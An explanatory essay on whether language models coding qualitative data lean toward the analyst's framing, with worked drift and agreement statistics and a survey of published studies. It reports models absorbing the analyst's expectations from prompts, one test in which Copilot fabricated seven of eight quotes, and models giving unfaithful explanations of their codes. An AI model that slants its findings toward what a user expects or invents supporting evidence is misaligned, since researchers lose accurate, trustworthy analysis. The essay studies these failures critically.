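# Do language models drift toward the analyst's framing when coding qualitative data?

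## How is qualitative data coded, and how do language models do it?

Qualitative coding means attaching short labels, called codes, to pieces of text so that researchers can count, compare or interpret what people said. The text may be an interview transcript, a focus-group discussion or a short comment at the end of a survey. Health researchers, sociologists and software engineers all use this slow process.

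Since about 2023, some researchers have passed part of their coding to large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that write text in reply to an instruction, called the prompt. The analyst usually writes the prompt and has a question, often a theory, and sometimes an expected result. The prompt's framing is whatever in it conveys the analyst's view of the data. Experiments are needed to show whether framing changes the codes the model returns. Where it could do so depends on how coding works.

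### One excerpt, coded twice

Suppose a hospital has moved its shift rota onto a phone app, and an interviewer asks a nurse about it. An invented answer:

> "You can swap shifts from your sofa now, which is great with the kids. Before, I'd go and ask Dana, and she'd know if my mum was ill. Now it just comes up accepted or declined."

In deductive coding, the analyst applies codes from a codebook, a list written before the reading begins. For each entry, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, ask for a label, a definition, a rule for what to include, a rule for near misses to exclude, and a short example. An entry for the rota study might have the label CONVENIENCE and the definition "the app saves the nurse time or effort". It would include swapping shifts from home, exclude remarks on how easy the app is to learn, and give the example "I did it on the bus". The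 nurse's first sentence gets that code, and the last gets UNEXPLAINED DECISIONS if the codebook contains it. No code fits the sentence about Dana, which whoever wrote the codebook did not anticipate, so the coder must leave it blank, put it in a residual category or stretch another code to fit.

In inductive coding, the coder creates the codes while reading. Here they might be "swapping from home", "asking someone who knows your life" and "a yes or no without a reason", so the coding now includes what the nurse said about Dana. Suppose other nurses mention a ward sister who kept Fridays free for a colleague's prayers, or a refusal that arrived the day before a funeral. The analyst could then combine several codes into a theme, which is a broader pattern of meaning. The theme might be that the app made swaps easier but that whoever grants them no longer knows the nurses. A colleague studying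 childcare with the same interviews might instead build the theme "flexibility for parents", and could cite the nurse's first sentence as support.

### From codes to themes

Most of the LLM studies follow the version of thematic analysis that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke first published in 2006. *Thematic analysis*, their online guide to the method, describes six phases. The researcher reads and rereads the data, codes all of it, generates initial themes from the codes, reviews those themes against the dataset, defines and names them, and writes up the analysis. Moving back and forth between phases is normal.

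Braun and Clarke explain in *Everything changes… well some things do* that they renamed the third phase, formerly "searching for themes", because "searching" let readers imagine themes as real things waiting inside the data. In their account, the researcher generates themes, which reflect everything the researcher brings, including training, values and assumptions. They also distinguish a theme from a topic summary. "Experiences of the app" would be a topic summary because it collects whatever nurses said on one subject, while the pattern about strangers is a theme because a central idea holds the material together.

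Thematic analysis is a family of methods that treat the researcher's viewpoint differently. In coding-reliability approaches, several coders use one codebook and aim to reach the same answer. Braun and Clarke's reflexive approach makes the researcher's interpretation part of the method. Some scholars reject any use of language models for reflexive analysis. In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues speak for 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries, who hold that such analysis needs a human with a position of their own.

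Open survey answers are usually coded more simply, because they are short and numerous. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. It uses 5,072 answers from members of a German survey panel explaining why they took part. Two survey researchers independently sorted every answer into one of 22 categories, such as interest, incentive or dutifulness, and a senior expert settled the disagreements. The language models then sorted the answers one at a time, with no memory of earlier answers and with the same 22 categories in a new random order each time.

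That is deductive coding, but researchers can also code survey answers inductively. For *Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (2025), a survey of more than 18,000 people about learning computer science, the researchers sent GPT-4o all the answers to a question and asked it to define the topics. Two of them checked the groups by hand and added topics. To protect privacy, the team replaced the answers in the public dataset with the categories, so nobody outside the team can recode the originals.

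A team coding many long interviews has to decide how the codes from one transcript will fit those from the next. One solution is to build a codebook on a sample and apply it to all the interviews. Tamme and colleagues did this with 668 workplace interviews on six topics, which they cut into 13,166 units. Eight models each read the same 15 interviews per topic and wrote a codebook under the same prompt. The codebooks differed a good deal. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes per topic, while DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 made a separate code for protected time and recovery, while GPT-4.1 covered the whole area with three codes, none of them about recovery. The prompt's wording cannot explain these differences, since every model got the same prompt. But each model wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the differences may be rerun noise, the variation that appears when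 one model gets the same prompt and data again.

The other solution is to code in batches and reconcile the codes afterwards. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 code interviews with 31 disabled students in four batches, then pool the codes into a single codebook and build themes from it.

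### A pipeline, step by step

*LLM-TA* (Raza, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that shows the usual steps clearly. The data came from nine focus groups with 42 parents of children who have a rare congenital defect of a coronary artery. Three researchers had already spent about 30 person-hours analysing the transcripts by hand and identified twelve themes. The pipeline used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far less capable than current models, but newer pipelines still follow much the same steps.

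The first step is to split the transcripts. Half of these ran to more than 11,457 words, and Raza and colleagues cut them into chunks of at most 1,500. Every model has a context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Some windows now hold a million tokens (word fragments) or more, so transcripts no longer have to be split just because they are long. Splitting can still help. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* that performance can fall as the input grows, even when all of it fits, and that users of chat interfaces may not notice when part of an overlong upload has dropped out. But splitting also means that the model codes each chunk without the rest of the transcript. If Dana first appears in one chunk and the complaint about refusals in the next, the two can only be linked in a later step.

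The researcher then asks the model for codes. Raza and colleagues told the model to act as a researcher doing inductive thematic analysis, gave it detailed background on the transcripts and asked for an exhaustive list of codes, each with a name, a description and supporting quotes. The model returned about one code per 225 words, or about fifty for a transcript of median length. The quotes let a person check each code against what the parent said. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) also ask for a written justification of every code.

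Hundreds of codes from separate chunks will overlap, so a person or a program has to merge them. LLM-TA does little more than stack the codes and divide the stack into groups. A later pipeline from some of the same researchers, tested on the same nine transcripts among other data, has explicit rules for merging (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data*). It computes how close each pair of codes is in meaning and, for the close pairs, has the model decide whether the two are equivalent, one is a special case of the other, or they are unrelated. The pipeline merges equivalent codes, folds rare codes into a broader code if they have one, and deletes rare codes that don't. It logs each operation, so a reader can trace any theme back to its quotes. But before anyone looks at a theme, the deletion rule can remove an experience that only one parent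 described.

Then the model groups codes into themes. In LLM-TA, it drafted preliminary themes for each group of codes, and a final prompt instructed it to combine them, focusing on the participants' experiences, needs and "meaningful outcomes". The human analysts were also looking for meaningful outcomes, and each of their twelve themes was one. The whole run took under ten minutes, or 90 when the model also criticised and revised its own themes. Model-built themes can be coarser than human ones. The pipeline in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) grouped its codes into fewer and much larger themes than the human analyst did.

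As a last step, one of the researchers behind the original twelve themes checked LLM-TA's output by hand and found it helpful but flawed. One theme gave great weight to the financial burden of care, which parents had rarely mentioned. Another, "Finding relief in a diagnosis after health crises", was based on the dramatic cardiac-arrest cases, although most parents whose child's defect was found by chance had described more anxiety, not relief. A third changed a wish for full understanding into a wish for simple information. Every version of LLM-TA had the study background in its prompt, so the comparison cannot show whether these errors came from the background, the model or the splitting of the text into chunks. Raza and colleagues attribute some of the errors to missing clinical knowledge and suggest adding more of it to the prompt.

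### Where framing can enter

That suggestion is reasonable, but it also adds framing. The analyst's view can enter a coding prompt in at least eight places. The sample lines below come from the invented rota study, and they all suggest, some more openly than others, that the app isolates nurses.

| Entry point | Sample line |
|---|---|
| Role | "You are a specialist in how technology damages workplace relations." |
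| Study description | "The interviews come from a project on the human cost of automated rotas." |
| Research question | "How has the app weakened contact between nurses and managers?" |
| Code definitions | "ISOLATION: any mention of a task that no longer involves another person." |
| Examples | "'I did the swap on the bus': code as ISOLATION." |
| Stated belief | "We expect most nurses to feel cut off." |
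| Cues attached to the text | "Nurse 14, resigned in June:" |
| Follow-up requests | "You found very little isolation. Please look again." |

Few published prompts are this blunt, but most of the slots are in ordinary use. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) worked with interviews of Black men who had survived shootings, and marked two of the slots as variables. The "identity" slot held a role such as "an African American Studies anthropologist", and the "context" slot held the purpose of the study. They also asked for "themes" where a human coder would have said "codes", because the word "codes" often led the models to discuss slang. The prompt printed in *LLM or Human?* (2026) has a slot for the research question and tells the model to find themes that convey the essence of what participants are saying in answer to it.

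The study description can be long. Markelius and colleagues told their model the purpose of the study, its design (a comparison of a robot and a voice assistant, each in two support roles), who the participants were and the analytic focus. One of the five themes the model returned was "Comparing Interaction Modes", which nearly restates the design. But the participants were students who had used both devices, and they may well have compared them unprompted.

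Prompts that describe a study to the model often include its theory too. Ornelas and colleagues open their prompt with the research context and theoretical constructs, then supply quotes that researchers have already sorted by construct, which gives the model another cue. Their worked example uses observational learning, the idea that people learn by watching others. One engineer said of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4 justified its code for this remark by saying that learning occurs through perceiving a lack of authenticity in leaders. The quoted remark doesn't describe any learning. The full interview may have, and Ornelas and colleagues had chosen the excerpt for that construct, so the example shows how theory can enter a code but doesn't establish that the theory changed it.

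Framing is harder to spot in code definitions and examples because they look like plain instructions. Under the sample definition of ISOLATION, the swap the nurse made from the sofa counts as isolation because it no longer involves Dana. A coder who followed that definition would report isolation in many places where nurses had reported convenience. A pipeline sends the same instructions with every chunk, so any slant they cause will tend to go in the same direction throughout the dataset, and coding more interviews will not average it out.

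Advice on prompting is to fill several of these slots. Khalid and Witmer (2025), in *Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis*, reviewed twelve studies that had published their prompts. Five gave the model a role, seven described the research setting and three supplied coded examples. (They use "framing" only for roles and background information, which is narrower than the use above.) From this practice they derive a four-step procedure in which the researcher may assign a role, state the research question, describe the data, add examples and refine the responses. They suggest that examples can steer the model toward an outlier phenomenon of particular interest, and that a researcher might tell the model how much the task matters to a thesis.

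The refinement step has the least protection against a slant. In one of the twelve studies, the researchers argued with the model, suggesting changes and giving reasons, until they reached agreement. Khalid and Witmer describe rewording the prompt until the researcher gets the desired response. An analyst who stops there is ending the analysis based on the kind of answer they wanted, even if none of the prompts stated a belief.

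The same guidelines warn researchers to keep "pre-conceived notions or assumptions" out of the prompt, but they do not explain how to do that while also supplying a research question, which already assumes that some things are worth noticing and others are not. They also raise a doubt about the twelve studies they reviewed. All twelve reported that models performed well, mostly on the basis that the models' themes resembled human ones. But the analysts who did the human coding also wrote the prompts, which may account for some of the resemblance.

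## What counts as drift toward the analyst's framing, and when is it a fault?

Suppose 200 nurses answer an open survey question about their rota app. An analyst suspects that they don't trust it, mentions this in the prompt, and has a model code the answers. The model codes 78 of them as DISTRUST. That count alone doesn't show whether the analyst's suspicion affected the coding, because 78 nurses may in fact distrust the app. To find out, the analyst would need to know how many answers the same model would code as DISTRUST if the prompt left out the suspicion.

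Framing drift is this kind of counterfactual quantity. Take one code, one set of texts and one model. Have the model code the texts under framing A, which favours the code, and again under framing B, which does not. Then:

drift = share of units with the code under A − share of units with the code under B

A unit is whatever receives the codes, such as a survey answer or an interview passage. The difference counts as drift toward the framing only if it is positive and larger than rerun noise. A negative difference would also be an effect of framing, but it would mean that the model had moved away from the analyst's view.

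Nobody can directly observe this drift in a human coder, because someone who has read the answers while expecting distrust can't reread them as if they had never expected it. Experimenters have to give the two framings to different people, so differences between the people get mixed in with the effect of the framing. The same model can code the answers under both framings, because its second run can start with no memory of the first.

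Neither framing is free of suggestion, because even a prompt that only asks the model to apply DISTRUST where it fits implies that distrust is worth looking for. Below, "neutral" means that the prompt states no expected result.

### Two hundred answers, coded twice

The figures in this example are invented. The neutral prompt gives DISTRUST to 60 of the 200 answers. A loaded prompt, identical except for a sentence saying that the team expects nurses to distrust the app, gives it to 78. The share rises from 30% to 39%, so the drift is 9 percentage points. The totals hide some of the movement:

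| | Loaded prompt: DISTRUST | Loaded prompt: no code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt: DISTRUST | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Neutral prompt: no code | 24 | 116 | 140 |
| Total | 78 | 122 | 200 |

Under the loaded prompt, 24 answers gained the code and 6 lost it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, ignores the 170 answers that stayed the same and asks whether the 30 that changed lean one way. If the extra sentence had no effect, a changed answer would be as likely to lose the code as to gain it, and one would expect about 15 of each. The test squares the difference between gains and losses and divides by the number of changes:

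(24 − 6)² / 30 = 324 / 30 = 10.8

If the sentence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries (p ≈ 0.001). The size of the drift is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 14 points.

McNemar's test allows for rerun noise as long as answers change independently of one another. Suppose rerunning the neutral prompt changes 12 answers, six in each direction. Some of the 30 changes above would then be noise too, but noise adds about equally to gains and losses, so it mostly cancels out. Independence is a fair assumption when the model codes each answer in a separate request, as in the German survey study described earlier. If the model codes all 200 answers in a single request, one lenient run could add a dozen codes at once, and the test result would look like a framing effect.

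Running each prompt several times shows how much the counts vary by chance. If the neutral counts range from 57 to 63 and the loaded counts from 74 to 81, the difference between prompts is much larger than the variation between runs. If the neutral counts range from 55 to 80, a single loaded count of 78 is not evidence of drift.

A drift of zero doesn't prove that the framing was harmless, either. If 15 answers gained the code and 15 others lost it, the shares would match, even though the loaded prompt might have changed what the code captured, say from distrust of the software to distrust of the managers behind it. To notice this, the analyst would have to count the changed answers as well as the totals, and compare that count with the number that change between reruns.

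### Standing bias and supplied theory

A model can also have a standing bias, which means it leans toward a code under every prompt. It might, for instance, treat any complaint about software as distrust. Both prompts would then give the same inflated count, and subtracting one from the other would hide the bias. Only a comparison with another reading of the text can reveal it. If the bias matches the analyst's view, a reader who sees only one coding can't tell it from drift. The theme in LLM-TA that gave too much weight to the financial burden of care could have come from either standing bias or drift.

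Correct use of a theory is harder to separate from drift, because the formula gives a positive number for both. Suppose the analyst defines distrust as "checking the app's decisions by some other route". A model that follows this definition will code "I still ring the ward to check" as distrust, which it may not have done before. The share coded as distrust then rises because the definition changed, and the model has applied it correctly. For the formula to isolate the effect of an expectation, both prompts must contain the same codebook.

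An analyst can also write the expected result into a definition, as in the sample entry for ISOLATION. That is the analyst's fault, and readers can see it if the codebook is published.

### Drift and error are different quantities

Suppose that someone reads the 24 gained answers closely, without knowing which prompt produced which code, and finds that 15 express distrust and nine do not. On these 24 answers, the model made 15 mistakes with the neutral prompt and nine with the loaded prompt.

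The six lost answers can narrow that gap but not reverse it. If all six did express distrust, dropping them was a mistake, and each prompt made 15 mistakes on the changed answers. If none did, the neutral prompt made 21 mistakes and the loaded one made nine. In either case, the loaded prompt is at least as accurate as the neutral one.

If the loaded prompt correctly dropped the six, and the 170 answers that didn't change were coded correctly, the true count is 54 + 15 = 69. The neutral prompt's count is nine too low and the loaded prompt's is nine too high, so each misses the true share by 4.5 points, while the drift between them is 9 points.

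Error can also occur without drift. If 20 of the 116 answers that the model left uncoded under both prompts did express distrust, those misses would add 10 points of error without changing the drift figure.

The loaded sentence may have made the model accept weaker evidence, which would explain why some of the added codes were right and others wrong. The model would then code distrust for nurses who expressed it indirectly, but also for some who didn't express it at all. This can distort a comparison even where the individual codes are right. If the study compares distrust with satisfaction, the sentence would have lowered the standard of evidence only for distrust. A matching sentence about satisfaction might have led the model to find just as many satisfied nurses whom the neutral prompt had missed.

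### Two standards for judging drift

Whether the 9 points are a fault depends on what the coding is for. Content analysis, which sorts texts into categories and counts them, treats coding as measurement. The codebook should determine the result, so coders who apply it properly should reach the same codes whatever the analyst hopes to find. Coding-reliability approaches to thematic analysis share this aim. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) traces these approaches to positivism, the view that research should establish objective facts.

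By this standard the drift is a fault, since the codebook stayed the same and only the expectation changed. The 15 correct gains don't change that. A thermometer that reads higher whenever the doctor expects a fever is faulty, even if some of the patients have one. The analyst can still use the 15 answers to improve the codebook. If several of those nurses keep their own record of what the app has told them, the codebook can list that as a sign of distrust, which gives the model a rule for finding it under a neutral prompt.

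Reflexive thematic analysis starts from a different idea of knowledge. Braun and Clarke hold that knowledge is always partial and situated, and that the researcher's subjectivity is a resource. *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) advises against calling this subjectivity "bias" and against describing the researcher's influence as merely possible rather than inevitable. A former ward manager and a software designer would read the 200 answers differently, and by this standard they should. If a model read the answers first with one person's concerns in mind and then with the other's, the formula would show drift, but that alone would not be evidence of a fault.

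In the same guidelines, Braun and Clarke also advise against formulating research questions as hypotheses or as expectations about what the study might find, and the loaded prompt does this. They object because such questions belong to a different kind of research from theirs, whereas content analysts worry about contamination. Their advice still shows that a lens is different from an expected result. With a theory of how people come to trust institutions, the coder knows what to notice in an answer, but the answer may still turn out either way. A coder who reads "We expect nurses to distrust the app" is given the expected answers in advance. A question such as "How has the app weakened contact between nurses and managers?" looks like a lens but works as an expectation, because it assumes that the app has weakened contact.

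In many studies, it is unclear which standard the researchers want to meet. Some methods also fall between the two. Framework analysis, which is popular in health research, uses a structured codebook, but coding accuracy is not its main mark of quality. Braun and Clarke reviewed 31 health-promotion papers that cited their work on thematic analysis. Only two called their method reflexive, 22 cited none of their work except the original 2006 article, and it was often hard to tell which approach a paper had used. As a rough rule, the standard depends on the claim. If a paper reports that 39% of nurses distrust the app, that is a measurement and has to meet the measurement standard, even if the methods section describes the analysis as reflexive.

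### The dispute over AI in reflexive analysis

In the open letter mentioned earlier, Jowsey and colleagues reject the use of generative models in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding, so for them the question of how a model should follow the analyst's lens doesn't arise. They argue that a model predicts text statistically and understands neither the world nor the meaning of language. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, which are serious concerns but don't bear on whether codes drift.

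If they are right, a model that leans toward the analyst's view has no position from which to interpret the data, and its coding is closer to repeating the analyst's reading than to providing a second one.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, replies that the letter relies on a philosophical claim about minds when it needs evidence. De Paoli borrows from Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines think with a test of what they can do, and would ask whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's.

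*Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025), which supplied some of the case against models, reports a test of Microsoft's Copilot on five open datasets. One dataset held interviews with parents who had traits of borderline personality disorder and with practitioners who support such parents. Copilot produced themes for the parents only, and seven of its eight quotes were fabricated. According to De Paoli, the testers had given it the whole dataset at once, with one long prompt covering every phase of the analysis. In an experiment included in the reply, De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and split the work into steps. This produced themes for both groups, and De Paoli could match most of them to the original researchers' themes by their labels. De Paoli's analysis had 273 quotes, and all 21 in a sample were in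 the transcripts, although the model had left words out of four of them.

That is a good answer to the charge that models invent their evidence, at least for this dataset. We can't infer anything about drift from it, because De Paoli did not vary the framing. A model can also assign a genuine quote to a code that the quote doesn't support. One interviewee said that parents "would need a way to regulate their emotions", perhaps a mindfulness course. The original researchers used the remark under the theme of managing emotions. GPT-4o coded it as "Parenting Emotional Communication Strategies", although the quoted words are not about communication.

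De Paoli also recommends adjusting the prompts until the results are "good enough". The risk, as with Khalid and Witmer's refinement step, is that the analyst stops once the results match what they hoped to find.

One part of the letter's argument still holds after the experiment. Reflexive analysis can accept a reading shaped by a particular position because somebody holds that reading, can explain where it came from, and can give it up after rereading the interview. If a model codes 273 passages and nobody returns to them, nobody has held those readings. A more capable model wouldn't change this, but an analyst might by rereading each passage and then adopting or rejecting the code.

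Greenhalgh takes a similar position in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, sharing the letter's concerns about meaning-making and bias but rejecting a general ban, and distinguishing analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) also argue for critical use over refusal in *Beyond Binary Positions*. The difficulty for this middle position is that rereading helps only if the analyst does it attentively. An analyst who begins from the model's codes has already seen one answer, which may be the one their own prompt suggested.

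### Should the model argue back?

Some researchers want the model to question the analyst's interpretation rather than extend it. Khan, Kegalle and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Thematic Analysis*, call language models "notoriously suggestible" but think that careful prompting can make them challenge assumptions and raise other readings. The research note *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* suggests using models to find negative cases, which don't fit the interpretation. Many of the 20 qualitative researchers whom Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* also saw models as promising partners for discussion.

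One anecdote suggests that a model's disagreement can help analysts question their own framing. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes a study of schoolchildren's group discussions in which a model counted a pupil's personal story as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had dismissed the story, and the disagreement made them reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative analysis, and so has an interest in choosing this example, but it is believable that disagreement would have this effect. A model that had picked up the analysts' assumptions from the prompt would have dismissed the story too, giving them no reason to reconsider.

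*A Framework For Discussing LLMs as Tools for Qualitative Analysis* (Eschrich and Sterman, 2024) proposes having the model search for counter-examples to a human's interpretation, with a human deciding what each one means. The proposal builds on a practice that positivists and constructivists share, which is to discard an account that observation contradicts. They differ in that positivists look for the account that corresponds to reality, while constructivists hold that no account can be shown to do so and explore the various accounts that fit. Under the proposal, every interpretation starts with a person, and the model can't overturn one alone. The paper leaves open how well this would work in practice.

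A request for counter-examples is also a framing, so a suggestible model may return passages that don't contradict anything. That error is fairly easy to correct, because a person reads each passage and can reject it. An empty list is more dangerous, because it may mean either that the data contain no counter-examples or that the model has adopted the analyst's framing and now misses them.

### Can a declared lens excuse support that isn't there?

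Both of Eschrich and Sterman's camps reject readings that the data contradict. For short texts this is a weak test, because a short text contradicts very little. Imagine that these three answers were among the 24 that gained the DISTRUST code:

- "I screenshot every swap in case it disappears."
- "I still ring the ward to check."
- "I do my swaps on the bus."

None of them rules out distrust, but they differ in how much they support it. The screenshot is good evidence by either standard. The phone call could show distrust or conscientiousness, and a content analyst needs a codebook rule to decide which. A reflexive analyst may use a theory about how people check on systems they don't rely on to read the call as distrust, provided the write-up makes that argument. The nurse on the bus may also distrust the app, but nothing in the answer suggests it.

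A declared lens can justify the code for the phone call but not the one for the bus, because a lens is a way of reading what someone said, and the nurse in the bus example said nothing that bears on trust. Declaring the lens tells readers where the analyst stood, but it adds no evidence. In Braun and Clarke's own method, the researcher reviews themes against the dataset, which would be pointless if declaring a position were enough to support them. So if the nine mistaken gains included cases of both kinds, a content analyst would fault the model for all nine, and a reflexive analyst could defend only those like the phone call.

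The declaration also has to cover what the prompt contained. If the analyst told the model that nurses were expected to distrust the app, writing "We approached the data with an interest in trust" does not disclose that.

One objection is that requiring textual support quietly applies the measurement standard to interpretive work. The underlying concern is real, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that building language models into analysis software may impose positivist approaches on interpretive research. The objection partly holds against the drift formula, because comparing shares requires fixed units and stable codes, and a reflexive analyst may have neither. But asking which words support a reading doesn't presuppose a single correct one, since two analysts can point to the same sentence and defend different readings of it. The support also doesn't have to be explicit or in the same sentence.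 In a long interview, something the nurse said twenty minutes earlier might make the remark about the bus significant, whereas a one-line survey answer has no such context.

Asking the model for its reasons will not settle the matter. It could generate the explanation that the nurse swaps shifts on the bus to keep the app's decisions away from colleagues, which would sound like an interpretation. *From bullshit to friction* agrees with the letter that models are incapable of genuine reflexive analysis, and it describes their self-explanations as unfaithful, meaning that the reasons they give may not be how they reached the answer. The analyst has to compare the reason with the seven words the nurse wrote, and an analyst who expected distrust from the start may be too easily persuaded.

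## How is agreement with human coders measured, and what does it miss?

To evaluate a model as a coder, researchers have people code some of the same texts, treat those codes as the reference coding, and report how closely the model's codes match. If the model matches about as well as a second person does, they usually conclude that it can code the rest. But they rarely test for framing drift, and most of the common measures depend on how many mismatches there are and show little about whether the mismatches are mostly in the same direction.

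### Measures for a fixed codebook

Suppose people have also coded the 200 answers about the rota app and marked 60 as DISTRUST (the figures are again invented). Model A also marks 60, with 10 false positives (answers that only the model marks) and 10 false negatives (answers that only the people mark). Model B marks all 60 answers that the people marked and adds 20 false positives.

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the two codings match. Each model differs from the people on 20 answers, so each has 90%. The trouble with this measure is that two coders who applied a code at random would still agree quite often. Cohen's kappa allows for that chance agreement:

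κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if both coders applied the code at random, each as often as they really did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The people and model A both mark 30% of the answers. By chance they would both mark 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them and both leave 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% unmarked, so pₑ is 0.58:

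κ for model A = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76

Model B marks 40%, so pₑ is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54:

κ for model B = (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78

By a convention from 1977, values above about 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the coders' codes were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha can handle any number of coders and missing data, and it can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. With two coders and one yes-or-no code, it is close to kappa.

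Precision is the share of the model's marks that the human coders also made. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the human coders' marks that the model also made. Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, their harmonic mean.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked | 60 (30%) | 80 (40%) |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 | 0.78 |
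| Precision | 83% | 75% |
| Recall | 83% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Model B overstates the share of distrustful nurses by 10 points, yet it scores higher on kappa, alpha and F1. The slant itself slightly raises its kappa. Because model B and the human coders mark at different rates, they would agree less often by chance, so the same 90% agreement produces a higher kappa.

Percent agreement depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, which is 20 for both models. The error in the share depends on the difference between them, which is 0 for model A and 20 for model B. Precision and recall show the slant when read side by side, but F1 hides it by combining them. The simplest remedy is to report the model's share next to the human coders' share. McNemar's test, used earlier to compare two prompts, also works on these mismatches. It gives (20 − 0)² / 20 = 20 for model B, far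 more than chance would produce.

### Rare codes

In real interviews, most codes apply to few passages, so percent agreement is high for almost any coder. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, compared how models and people coded a two-hour focus group in which seven people with experience of long-term illness discussed a proposed AI tool to support physical activity. A panel of three researchers drew up ten codes and decided whether each one applied to each passage, making 1,240 yes-or-no decisions. Two other researchers, who did not know the background of the study, applied the same codes to the same passages, as did ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, an application built on ChatGPT.

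The two researchers agreed with the panel on 92.7% of the decisions, and the models agreed with it on 93.5%. Mean kappa was 0.34 for both groups. Percent agreement was much higher than kappa because the panel applied a code in only 7.8% of the decisions, so a coder who never applied any code would have agreed with it 92.2% of the time. The models found 30% of the codes the panel applied, and the researchers found 34%.

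Hill and colleagues concluded that the models were no worse than the people. Their formal test used Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that drops less than kappa when a code is rare. The models averaged 0.93 and the people 0.92, and a model could score up to 0.03 below the people and still pass. But a coder who left every passage blank would also have scored about 0.92, well inside that margin. The equal kappas and similar recall are better evidence for the conclusion, and they suggest that the models and people missed about the same amount.

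The panel's first two members had a much higher kappa, 0.93, before they settled their differences, but the second member reviewed the first one's codes instead of coding the transcript afresh. The two researchers who worked alone reached only 0.25 and 0.42 against the panel. Part of that gap may come from their not knowing the study, but part is probably because people who start from existing codes leave most of them unchanged. This can also happen when people check a model's suggestions.

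Rare categories also make kappa unstable. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, score interviews with mathematics teachers for evidence of four ideas, from 0 (none) to 2 (explicit). For covariance, the way two quantities change together, the model agreed with the experts on 93% of the 60 test transcripts. AC1 was 0.97, but kappa was 0.20. Running the prompt ten times and taking the majority score raised agreement to 97%, a difference of about two transcripts, and raised kappa to 0.49.

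### Agreement as closeness to the analyst

The same study's procedure, called the Smart Coder framework, is an example of how researchers usually raise agreement. Two experts scored the transcripts and settled their differences by discussion. The team then reworded the rules and examples in the prompt until kappa between the model's scores and the experts' passed 0.61 on five transcripts. On the 60 test transcripts, kappa was 0.36 to 0.43 with the initial prompts and 0.49 to 0.61 with the refined ones. The gain was substantial, but smaller than the results on the five transcripts suggested, where the chosen prompt had reached 0.74. The best version matched all four of the experts' scores for a transcript only 47% of the time.

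Tang and colleagues compare this refinement to training a human coder, who also needs practice on borderline cases. Kappa rises whether the refinement clarifies a vague rule or fits the prompt to the habits of two particular experts.

Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or wouldn't date a Republican or a Democrat. One answer, "I don't want to get caught in the crossfire of politics", counts as unwilling because of conflict. Hudde and Taflinger developed 15 such codes and applied them to all the answers, discussing each difference until they agreed. Two master's students and eight models then coded the answers using the written instructions.

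The students reached kappas of 0.65 and 0.66 against the researchers' codes, and 0.60 against each other. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72 against the researchers' codes, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also beat both students. None of these three models fell far below both students on any single code. The smallest models did worse, but the results are good evidence that a current model can follow a fairly subtle codebook. Many earlier tests used one-line answers and two- or three-way choices, and this one goes beyond them.

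Hudde and Taflinger also added 200 answers they had coded themselves to the prompt. Nearly every model agreed with them more as a result, and the gain was largest on ambiguous answers, which at least one student had coded differently from the researchers. Those answers leave the most room for a coder's own view. The models may have learned from the examples where one code ends and the next begins, or they may have learned which way the two researchers tend to lean when an answer is unclear. Either would count as improvement, because accuracy is measured against the researchers' codes.

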